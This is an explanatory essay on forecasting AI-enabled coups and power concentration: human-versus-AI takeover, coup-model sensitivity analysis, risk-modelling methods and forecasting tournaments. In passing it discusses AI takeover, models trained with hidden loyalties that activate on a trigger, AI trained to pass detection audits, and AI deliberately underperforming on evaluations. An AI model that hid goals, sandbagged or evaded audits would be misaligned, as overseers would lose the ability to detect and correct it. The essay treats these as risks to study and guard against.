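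Only some AI systems and some people would ever seize power, however, so the comparison should be between those groups rather than between averages. Davidson expects AI to have better values than humans on average but is much less certain about them, so the AI systems that seize power could still be worse than the people who do. Suppose that human values follow a bell curve with an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that AI values follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and that any person or AI system scoring below −2 seizes power. The people who seize power then score −2.4 on average, and the AI systems score −3.6.

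Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AI. Whether an AI system seizes power depends mainly on how firmly it respects rules and human control and less on how good its long-term goals are. Training could fail to instill that respect but still give the system partly good goals. A human who takes over the world is more likely than most people to be narcissistic or callous, and may be capable of revenge and sadism. Humans are also more likely than AI to make disastrous mistakes, although a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them.

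He also sees problems for his own view. Future systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward speed and productivity instead of kindness. If they took over, they might use the future for something with almost no value to people.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected that AI systems often learn goals their trainers did not intend, and saw no reason why humans should recognise those goals. The commenter also argued that AI is far more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction, which rules out any recovery, whereas people under a terrible dictatorship still have some chance of a better future.

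Another commenter replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a ruler who could replace everyone with AI companions might not bother to keep them alive. Someone else thought extinction could be preferable to a ruler who inflicted severe suffering. Another read Davidson's arguments and drew the opposite conclusion, that human takeover would be better in expectation.

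The possibility of recovery seems the strongest reason to prefer human rule, but that reason weakens as the regime becomes more permanent. If lock-in were absolute, survival would not make recovery possible, and the comparison would depend almost entirely on the rulers' values.

On AXRP later in 2025, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups perhaps second in importance, behind AI takeover. His earlier note compared takeovers of the whole world, whereas a coup might affect only one country, so the two views are compatible. He placed coups ahead of terrorism with AI-designed bioweapons because he finds it easier to see how a coup's effects could last. In his view, many people want power and would try to keep it, while hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, and defences against bioweapons would improve.

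### Discounting and moral views

A discount rate reduces the weight of future harm by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At rate r, one unit of harm in t years counts as 1/(1 + r)^t today. For the regime with a 90% chance of lasting 10 years and a 10% chance of lasting 1,000, the total discounted harm depends heavily on r.

| Discount rate | Expected duration after discounting | Share from the 1,000-year case |
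|---|---|---|
| 0% | 109 years | 92% |
| 0.1% | 72 years | 88% |
| 1% | 19 years | 54% |
| 3% | 11 years | 30% |

At an annual discount rate of 3%, a thousand years of tyranny is only about four times as bad as ten years of it, so an analyst can almost ignore whether the tyranny would be permanent. If the discount rate is zero, the estimate of harm depends almost entirely on how long the tyranny would last.

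The right rate depends on the reason for discounting. Economists discount money partly because they expect people in the future to be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. That reason doesn't apply to a year in prison. Some economists also give less weight to welfare simply because it comes later, a practice many philosophers reject. At a discount rate of 3% a year, if eight billion people each lost a year of life 1,000 years from now, the total loss would count for less than half a day of one person's life today.

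A better reason for discounting lost welfare is that the harm may never happen, because a war or natural disaster could end the regime, or humanity, first. A 0.1% chance of this each year works much like a 0.1% discount rate, and a long-lasting regime would still account for most of the expected harm. Analysts should not discount for the regime's collapse if their estimate of its duration already allows for it.

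Whether lock-in or extinction is worse can depend on one's moral view. Suppose lock-in reduces the welfare of a steady population of eight billion by a tenth for 1,000 years, a loss equivalent to 800 billion life-years. Suppose also that extinction takes 40 years from each of the eight billion people alive, a loss of 320 billion life-years. Lock-in is then two and a half times worse if we count only losses to people who actually live. If we also count the future lives that extinction prevents, the loss from extinction over the same 1,000 years is 8 trillion life-years, ten times the loss from lock-in.

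Other views don't fit the formula as easily. Someone who believes everyone has a right to a share in government would see serious harm in a kind and prosperous dictatorship, even if no welfare were lost. Someone who cares most about preventing extreme suffering would give little weight to lost prosperity and a great deal to whether the ruler was cruel.

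## Which assumptions change the result most?

Two forecasters can agree on every step of an argument and still reach very different numbers because they disagree about the inputs. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs and seeing how much the result changes. It works on any model with explicit assumptions, such as the steps towards a coup or the elasticity of substitution in an economic model. It helps identify which inputs are worth debating or measuring.

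### Building a formal model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general six-step method for turning an AI risk into a model with explicit inputs. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, developed the method on cyberattacks.

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possible cyberattacks, far too many to model, so the researchers picked a small set of important ones.
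2. Split each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, the chance that every step of an attack works, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each parameter for a world without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose indicators, which are measurable facts about an AI system that bear on the parameters. The researchers used benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
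5. Ask experts how each parameter would change as AI improves. For about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they estimate its value if that task were the hardest one an AI could reliably solve. They follow the IDEA protocol, so each answer comes with a range.
6. Run a simulation that combines all these ranges into a distribution of total harm.

The finished model can produce estimates such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion". When a better AI system comes out, an analyst can use its benchmark score to get a new estimate without consulting the experts again.

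The researchers also tested whether their reviewers were paying attention. They sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one expert.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of them, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses, while language models simulating experts gave estimates for all nine. For the ransomware attack, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimate of how much AI would increase the total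 risk was sometimes more than ten times the models' estimate. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

### Adapting the method to power concentration

Murray and colleagues think their method should also suit biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they don't claim this for risks that spread gradually through society, such as labour market disruption. The method fits a coup fairly well, because somebody has to attempt it and it proceeds in steps, but it doesn't fit gradual oligarchy.

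Even a model of coups would need different parameters from the cyber models. Ransomware gangs are numerous and attack repeatedly, so a model can use an average attack rate and correct it with next year's incidents. Only a handful of people could lead an AI-enabled coup, and each might try once or never, so a single probability that anyone tries would replace the number of attackers and the number of attempts. The estimate without AI is also harder to make, since no company has used AI to overthrow a modern state. The cyber models cover twelve months and count losses in dollars, whereas a coup model needs to cover decades and include lost political power in its measure of harm.

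The indicators would change most. Benchmarks measure what an AI system can do, but a coup depends just as much on who can use the system and who can stop them. Better indicators would be the gap between the leading developer and its rivals, the number of people with unrestricted access to its best models, and the share of hidden loyalties that auditors can find.

The method would also have to allow for feedback, such as when a company uses its profits to weaken regulation and then earns higher profits. Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. An analyst could still model the feedback by repeating the diagram for every year, but would then need many more estimates.

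### Words in place of numbers

Analysts who don't trust themselves to give a number can still write down which factors they would multiply. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask how much civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts add to catastrophic risk as AI improves. For terrorism, they multiply the rate of attempts by the chance of success and the severity of a successful attack. This has the same form as the coup model, with severity as an extra factor.

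They describe the parameters in the terms British intelligence analysts use, where "likely or probable" means a chance of roughly 55% to 75%. For example, they consider it unlikely that fighters bringing skills home from war zones will increase the number of attempted catastrophic attacks, but highly likely that those skills will make attempts more successful as AI advances.

Kempkey and colleagues warn that these words express confidence that a parameter will rise, not how far. A success rate that is "highly likely" to increase could go from 1% to 1.1% or to 20%. Nobody can multiply such judgements into a total, and the researchers don't try. Their approach reflects how little is known, but it can't show which parameter matters most, because that depends on the size of each increase.

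Kempkey and colleagues' discussion of great-power war also raises a problem for anyone modelling coups. The Cold War produced dozens of proxy conflicts and no direct war between the superpowers. That record could mean there was little pressure to escalate, or that there was a lot and leaders contained it. They believe leaders contained it, and support this with evidence about separate steps. For instance, American early-warning systems averaged almost three moderately serious false alarms a week between 1977 and 1984.

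Coups are rare in rich democracies. This may be because hardly anyone there wants to seize power, or because some people do but expect to fail. AI that made success easier would change little if the desire is missing, but a great deal if only the fear of failure has held people back. Counting successful coups can't show which explanation is right, though evidence about abandoned plots and narrow failures might.

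### Changing one input at a time

The illustrative coup model multiplies probabilities of 0.65 for control of the most capable AI, 0.4 for an attempt and 0.4 for its success, which gives 10.4%. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of control could plausibly range from 0.3 to 0.9, and the probabilities of an attempt and of success could each range from 0.1 to 0.7. The table shows how the result changes when one input varies across its range and the other two keep their original values.

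| Input | Range | Chance of a coup | High result divided by low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.3 to 0.9 | 4.8% to 14.4% | 3 |
| Attempt | 0.1 to 0.7 | 2.6% to 18.2% | 7 |
| Success | 0.1 to 0.7 | 2.6% to 18.2% | 7 |

Attempt and success change the result more than control does, although all three ranges are equally wide. The inputs are multiplied together, so the effect of each depends on the ratio of its highest value to its lowest. That ratio is seven for attempt and success (0.1 to 0.7) and three for control (0.3 to 0.9).

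The same fact makes low estimates easier to reach than high ones. Cutting the chance of an attempt from 0.4 to 0.1 divides the result by four, but raising it to 0.7 multiplies the result by only 1.75. Even if an attempt were certain to succeed, the chance of a coup would be 26%.

Setting every input to its lowest value gives 0.3%, and setting every input to its highest gives 44%. Both results are possible, but each requires the forecaster to be wrong in the same direction on all three inputs. Changing one input at a time can understate the range, because it ignores inputs that move together. If the probabilities of attempt and success rose together from 0.1 to 0.7, the result would rise from 0.65% to 32%, a much wider range than changing either one alone produces.

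A higher chance of success would probably tempt more people to try to seize power. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber models leave out this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

### Dividing up the uncertainty

Variance-based analysis lets all the inputs vary at once and asks how much of the spread in the result comes from each. Variance is a standard measure of spread. The calculation is simplest with logarithms, which turn a multiplication into a sum:

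log(coup) = log(control) + log(attempt) + log(success)

If the inputs are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of the three variances. Assume that each input is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on the logarithmic scale. Its variance is then proportional to the square of the logarithm of its highest value divided by its lowest:

- control: (ln 3)² = 1.21
- attempt: (ln 7)² = 3.79
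- success: (ln 7)² = 3.79

The total is 8.78, so control accounts for about 14% of the variance and the other two inputs for about 43% each. On the ordinary scale, with each input equally likely to take any value in its range, control accounts for about 16% and the other two for about 36% each. The remaining 13% or so comes from interactions, because a higher chance of success makes more difference when an attempt is likely.

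These shares depend on the ranges, which are invented. Someone who thinks open models might keep up with the best private ones could reasonably extend the range for control down to 0.1. Control would then account for 39% of the variance on the logarithmic scale, and attempt and success for about 31% each. That change in range alone would move control from the least important input to the most important. An analyst who publishes a ranking of assumptions therefore has to publish and defend the ranges too.

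Murray and colleagues also use logarithms, but to divide up an increase in risk rather than the uncertainty about it. Suppose AI made an attempt four times as likely and success twice as likely. The risk would rise eightfold, and the method would attribute two-thirds of the increase to the change in attempts, because log 4 is two-thirds of log 8. In their nine cyber models, none of the four parameters was consistently the main cause of the increase, and the number of attempts per attacker never was. A similar calculation for coups could show whether AI mainly makes people more willing to try or more likely to succeed, and the two problems need different safeguards.

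### Sampling thousands of possible futures

Most models are too complicated to solve with a simple formula, so analysts use Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how likely each outcome is under the model and the chosen ranges.

If each input in the coup model is equally likely to take any value in its range, independently of the others, the average result over many draws is 9.6%. The average is slightly below 10.4% because the middle of the range for control is 0.6 instead of 0.65. Half the results fall below about 7.7%, and nine in ten fall between about 2% and 24%. Results near the extremes of 0.3% and 44% are very rare.

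The average is the right figure for a forecaster who wants a single probability. The spread shows how far that estimate could move if somebody learned the true values of the inputs. More draws reduce the random error in the average but can't correct errors in the input ranges. With 10,000 draws, the random error is about 0.07 of a percentage point, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about whether the ranges are right.

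The sampling procedure can include some dependence between estimates. Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random for each draw and take every value from that person's ranges. This keeps each expert's answers together, so the results spread out more if some experts are consistently pessimistic and others consistently optimistic. Mixing one expert's view of attempts with another's of success would produce combinations that neither believes. In the coup model, using the same random value for attempt and success in each draw would raise the average from 9.6% to 11.4%.

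The shape of an estimate's range can affect the result as much as its middle value. In two of the cyber scenarios, the results implied that the AI of 2025 had made attacks less harmful. This was partly because the language models' estimates assumed that unreliable AI tools would slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the language models had replaced wide, lopsided ranges in the estimates without AI with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Cutting off a long tail of very high values lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same, so some of the apparent benefit of AI came only from how the language models expressed uncertainty.

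### When the structure matters more than the inputs

All these calculations assume that the model's structure is correct. Structural uncertainty is doubt about that structure, including which routes exist, which steps they need and how the steps affect one another.

The earlier variations on the coup model kept the average of every step the same, changed only the relationships between steps and routes, and gave results from 4.6% to 20.8%. That range is wider than the one the forecaster gets by moving control from 0.3 to 0.9, and someone who sampled only the original model would miss it.

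Routes missing from the model can matter even more, especially when the estimate is low. Modellers can account for them with a "leak", the probability that the event happens in some way the model doesn't describe. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, while accepting that they had not covered every route. Adding an independent 3% leak to the coup model raises the central estimate from 10.4% to 13.1% and the lowest from 0.3% to 3.3%, but barely affects the highest. Anyone who claims that the risk is well below 1% is therefore also claiming that routes nobody has thought of add very little to it.

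An analyst could also replace the steps with a single multiplier on a base rate. Kempkey and colleagues have two models of how smaller conflicts might lead to great-power war. One follows a single conflict as it draws in great powers and escalates, and the other treats smaller conflicts as a multiplier on the background risk. A forecaster could apply the second approach to coups, starting from Davidson's guess of 2% over 30 years for the United States without AI. A multiplier of 5 gives his 10%, and a range of 1 to 10 gives 2% to 20%. Nearly all the uncertainty is then in the multiplier. Control over AI is no longer an input, so a sensitivity analysis of this model can't show how much it matters.

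A single cause can also affect many inputs at once. The cyber models assume that benchmark scores reflect what an AI system can do, but testers may fail to bring out its full abilities, or the system may deliberately underperform. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if they added it to all their models. In the coup model, the equivalent might be how reliably people can control advanced AI.

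Analysts can deal with structural uncertainty by running several models and reporting all the results. If they want one number, they can average the results, weighting each model by how plausible they find it. For example, equal weights on a model with one route and independent steps (10.4%), one with one route and linked steps (16.3%), and one with two independent routes (19.7%) give an average of 15.5%. The weights are also a judgement, but other people can see them and object.

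### How far ahead is the leading developer?

The evidence on control is mixed. Forethought reported in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. That is a small group, but the top score had passed between them, which suggests that none had a secure lead.

Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. Governments might also merge projects for security reasons, and the leading project could protect its position by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them. But rivals have sometimes caught up quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that roughly matched a system OpenAI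 had previewed four months before.

The most helpful measurements here would be how often the lead changes hands and how many months open models trail the best private ones. Both are easy to track for released models, but companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. If open models trail the best released models by four months, and the leader keeps each new model to itself for three, the real gap is seven months. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect that companies may increasingly hold back their most advanced systems to gain a competitive advantage. Public scores would then become a worse measure of the real gap as that gap became more dangerous.

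Gaps in AI capability between companies also matter more when estimating the risk of a coup by a company than of one by a president. A head of government could gain control of military AI through his legal authority, even if a dozen companies were equally good at building it.

### How much could AI speed up research?

A lead of a few months matters far more if progress accelerates. Suppose the leader automates its research six months before its nearest rival, and this makes its progress ten times faster. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader will have made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. If automation only doubled the speed, the leader would have made one year's worth.

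The case for a large speed-up is that AI researchers are the scarcest workers in the industry, and a company that can copy them at will can use each generation of AI to build the next. Stix and colleagues call the result a "winner takes all" dynamic and point to early signs, such as Google using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024.

But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of research speed. If AI instantly did a fraction f of the work and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − f) times faster. For example, if coding is 40% of the work and AI does a quarter of the coding, f is 0.1 and research speeds up by only 11%. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do 90% of the work, including the parts that may be hardest to automate, such as choosing which experiments to run. Experiments also need computing power and time, which a larger workforce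 doesn't supply. It would be more useful to compare how long whole research projects take with and without AI at the companies that have the best systems.

The speed of research has a limited effect on the coup model's estimate if it changes only who controls AI. Even if a very small group were certain to be in control, the estimate would rise only from 10.4% to 16%. The effect would be larger if the speed of research also changed other steps. For example, if a large lead also raised the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, because outsiders could no longer detect hidden loyalties, the estimate would be 24%.

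### Who could stop an attempt?

The chance of success depends largely on checks inside companies and governments. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for AI systems that companies use only internally and wrote that governance "appears absent". But they also examined more than 20 laws and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and concluded that most could be read as covering internal use as well as public release. Regulators might therefore be able to act without waiting for entirely new laws.

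Stix and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance who may use their most capable internal systems and for what, and set up a board and a separate team to supervise this. Forethought adds that governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards while seizing power. Others, such as terms of service that the software enforces, would be harder to remove.

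The evidence on hidden loyalties is also mixed. Researchers have already trained AI systems to conceal their goals until a trigger appears. In 2025 this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover, according to Forethought, and detection methods will improve along with the deception. But auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and may not be allowed to see the training data.

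The chance that someone attempts a coup is the hardest input to measure, because surveys can't reveal which chief executives would seize power if they could. Forethought suggests that some leaders might consider a coup only if a clear opportunity arose, so stronger checks could reduce attempts as well as successes.

### The most useful measurement

The value of information is how much a decision would improve, on average, if the decision-maker learned something before choosing. Murray and colleagues want evaluators to focus on the experiments that could change the estimated risk most. For the company route to a coup, a test of whether auditors can find secret loyalties is a strong candidate.

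One team could plant hidden loyalties in some of twenty AI models, and a separate team of auditors could try to identify those models. If the auditors found nearly all of them, a forecaster might narrow the chance of success from 0.1–0.7 to 0.1–0.3. With the other inputs at their central values, the chance of a coup would then be 2.6% to 7.8%. If the auditors missed most of them, the forecaster might choose 0.5–0.7, which gives 13% to 18.2%. Total variance on the log scale would fall by 29% in the first case and 42% in the second. With the original ranges, learning the exact value of control would reduce it by only 14%.

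The test is even more useful if a decision depends on the answer. Suppose a government would pay for an expensive safeguard only if the chance of a coup were above 5%. With the other inputs at their central values, the estimate drops below 5% if control is under 0.31 or if success is under 0.19. If every value in the original ranges is equally likely, control has about a 2% chance of being that low, and success has about a 15% chance. Learning the true chance of success is therefore about seven times as likely to change the government's decision as learning the true value for control.

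The result would go out of date as AI improved, so auditors would have to repeat the test on each new generation of models. They would also need access to the company's strongest internal models, because a test on weaker public ones could make detection look easier than it is.

Auditors looking for hidden loyalties would learn little about the risk from a president whose AI systems obey him openly. To test for that risk, they could put military AI in a simulated constitutional crisis and record how often it carried out illegal orders from the commander-in-chief. Military AI systems from 2025 would probably have done badly, because their designers built them to follow instructions and left human operators to judge whether an order was legal.

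## How far can these numbers be trusted, and what are they good for?

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. We can check a weather forecaster's calibration by counting how often it rained on days given a 30% chance of rain. Forecasts of AI-enabled power concentration can't be checked this way because the event has never happened. The available evidence on calibration comes from the same kinds of forecasters answering other questions.

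### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews a contest that ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. They worked first alone, then with others from their own group, and finally in mixed teams. The institute's research director gives the main results in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

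| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The two groups disagreed about AI but agreed about natural disasters, so the experts were not simply gloomier about everything. Scientists have long records of natural disasters, but no such records exist for AI or for AI-enabled power concentration.

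In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that in four months of discussion neither side changed the other's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a broader set of disasters, the worried group answered 40% and the sceptics 30%. Karger concludes that both groups are concerned about AI but disagree strongly about when the danger will come.

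### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this result and three benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

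All four results depended on how fast AI improved, so the superforecasters' errors on them are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four results would happen, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. So an analyst can't correct a panel's forecasts by assuming that forecasters always underestimate technological progress.

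Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat rules that assume no change or extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a panel's median to one person's estimate, including Davidson's 10%.

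Participants who forecast the resolved questions more accurately were neither more nor less worried about risks by 2100, so their accuracy does not help us decide whose view of long-term risk to trust. Those questions also concerned weapons, energy and AI progress, so they did not test anyone's judgement about coups or democracy. If AI arrives sooner than panels expected, any danger that depends on it will also come sooner. But the tournament's two groups differed by only 14 years on when they expected advanced AI (2046 and 2060). Karger thinks they disagreed more about whether governments would regulate it and whether it would cause harm, and results on mathematics problems can't settle those questions.

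Gathering more evidence would take a long time. Davidson's 30-year estimate implies a 0.35% chance of a coup each year. At that rate, researchers would need about 850 country-years of records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one coup. They could get these from 30 similar democracies over 28 years, for example, but the technology would have changed long before then.

### How wording changes the answer

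The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both estimates fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters.

The organisers then asked the same group again, but this time they listed ten known probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

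This follow-up both switched from percentages to odds and added examples, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the switch. The examples probably mattered. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when researchers removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, in which case neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million measures their beliefs well.

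At the time of the interview, nobody had repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. The effect may be weaker among people who use probabilities every day, but a much smaller effect would still matter, since even a tenfold drop would turn Davidson's 10% into 1%.

The Delphi panel's 18% may partly reflect answers from experts with no opinion, who might have put 20 points on each of the five severity levels and so given catastrophe a 20% chance. This can't fully explain the figure, because the panel's average severity for power centralisation was 3.47 and an even split would give 3. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with pragmatic measures. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 70%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower,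 but experts might have reduced some of their answers if they had seen the total.

In November 2025 there was a dispute over what a percentage in a forecast meant. The Forecasting Research Institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked its panel of experts to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this predicted share as a 23% probability.

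Critics pointed out that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. Experts who are 51% sure and 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario would both answer 30%. The two figures can coincide. Suppose an expert sees a 51% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone would vote for "rapid", and otherwise expects no votes for it. The average share is then 51%, the same as the probability, but the most likely share is 100%, and the expert could reasonably have given either answer. The institute changed its wording in December.

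Critics also objected that even the slowest scenario in the question assumed quite capable AI. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some panellists thought this scenario had already arrived.

The difference between a vote share and a probability matters for an overall forecast of authoritarianism. The institute's panel later gave a 25% chance that at least two more large democracies would become authoritarian if AI progress was rapid. Multiplying that by the 23% vote share gives about 6%, but this treats the vote share as a probability.

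### Who chooses to answer

People who worry about AI may be more willing to complete surveys about its dangers. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and 2,778 (14%) took part. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the rest, and half the respondents were worried, then only a third of those invited would be worried.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how some researchers decided whether to take part in the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He objected that many presupposed a danger of extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey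 did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that people should know whether AI researchers consider such risks a concern. In response to earlier criticism, her team had also invited more people from a wider range of conferences.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation to take the survey, pointed out that it still left out the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who attend those conferences may worry less about extinction but more about the power of large technology companies. Leaving them out could make AI researchers look less worried about power concentration than they are, so the direction of the bias is less clear for power concentration than for extinction.

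Some respondents also have a stake in the companies whose leaders might seize power. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, though the answers were anonymous. Someone at an AI company might play down the chance that the company would abuse its power, which would lower the estimate, or exaggerate how capable its products will become, which would raise it. Excluding such people would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also remove much of the inside knowledge about who can use the most advanced systems.

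### Problems peculiar to power grabs

Even a carefully worded question can exclude relevant events. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about government restrictions on AI covered only a system's initial release. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

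Arguments about a power grab would be much harder to settle, because the people in power would have an interest in the answer. A president who postponed an election would say the constitution allowed it. A regime that controlled universities and the press could also pressure the local scholars who rate its democracy. Raters abroad would be safer but would see less of what was happening inside the government.

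Accuracy is also hard to reward when the answer may not be known for decades. The tournament set money aside to pay forecasters in 2024 and 2030 for accurate answers to its short-term questions. For its questions about 2100, it rewarded people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. This encourages careful answers if those groups are well informed, but it also rewards people for repeating the groups' mistakes.

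Unlike asteroids, people plotting to seize power can hide and adapt to attempts to detect them. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has built a secret loyalty into its AI, and uses a test that detects 90% of secret loyalties and never raises false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to 1.1%. But if the company knew about the test and trained the AI to pass it, the test might detect only 20% of secret loyalties, and the same result would lower the chance only to 8.2%. The auditor therefore can't learn much from a clean result without knowing how well the company prepared.

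A forecast can also change the probability of the event it describes. If a legislature reads that the risk is 10%, passes new safeguards and cuts it to 3%, the absence of a coup will not show that 10% was too high. Publishing a forecast could instead raise the risk if it convinced a president that a rival was about to seize power and that he had to act first. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by giving separate estimates with and without specific safeguards, although only one of those estimates can be checked against what happens.

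Opinions about particular leaders make these forecasts even harder. When asked whether an American president will carry out a coup, opponents of the current president may give a high number to express disapproval, and supporters may give a low one out of loyalty. Forecasts can reasonably differ between presidents, because some are more willing than others to break rules. Researchers could ask members of both parties the same question before and after the presidency passes from one party to the other. If the two groups swapped answers, party loyalty would probably explain much of their responses.

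### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Their argument is at least as strong for power concentration. We could trust a probability if it came from a record of similar events or followed from a well-tested theory. For power concentration, the historical rate depends on which past events are counted as similar, and no theory of how AI changes politics has a record of successful predictions. Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't help either, because in the tournament it was unrelated to their views about long-term risk.

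These estimates rest on personal judgement, which can vary enormously with the wording of a question. But once "10%" appears in a policy paper, officials may treat it like the measured failure rate of an aircraft part. They might then restrict open models or take control of AI companies because of a guess, and those measures could themselves concentrate power.

Philosophers and economists have long doubted that unique events have probabilities. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it looks unique depends on which events it is compared with. They also point out that governments already rely on beliefs about what is likely when they set a minimum wage or negotiate a trade deal. Likewise, a government that spends nothing on preventing an AI-enabled coup is acting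 as if the risk were tiny or the safeguards were not worth their cost.

Karger sees unstated forecasts in congressional hearings on AI, where speakers assume the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large. Stating a number lets other people criticise it. Critics could challenge the 23% forecast for rapid progress because the Forecasting Research Institute published both the question and the answer.

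This reply shows that officials can't avoid judging the risk, but not that a panel's average is better than their own judgement or that they need a precise figure. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about existential hazards and assessed the rigour of the methods behind them separately from their usefulness for policy. A forecast can be accurate without being useful for policy. According to Karger, American intelligence agencies tried forecasting systems that made accurate predictions, but the agencies did not build them into internal reports, partly because decision-makers wanted explanations as well as numbers.

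The objection is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, or to rank coups above another danger because one is estimated at 18% and the other at 17%. It is a weaker reason to avoid using rough probabilities to check whether a policy would still make sense if the estimates were badly wrong. Karger suspects that people whose estimates differ tenfold might still agree on particular measures, such as making AI companies liable for harm.

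### Deciding without a single probability

The simplest alternative is a range, such as "between 1% and 10%". This avoids false precision, but the forecaster has to explain whether the range describes disagreement among experts or one person's uncertainty. Someone still has to choose a policy that makes sense given that range.

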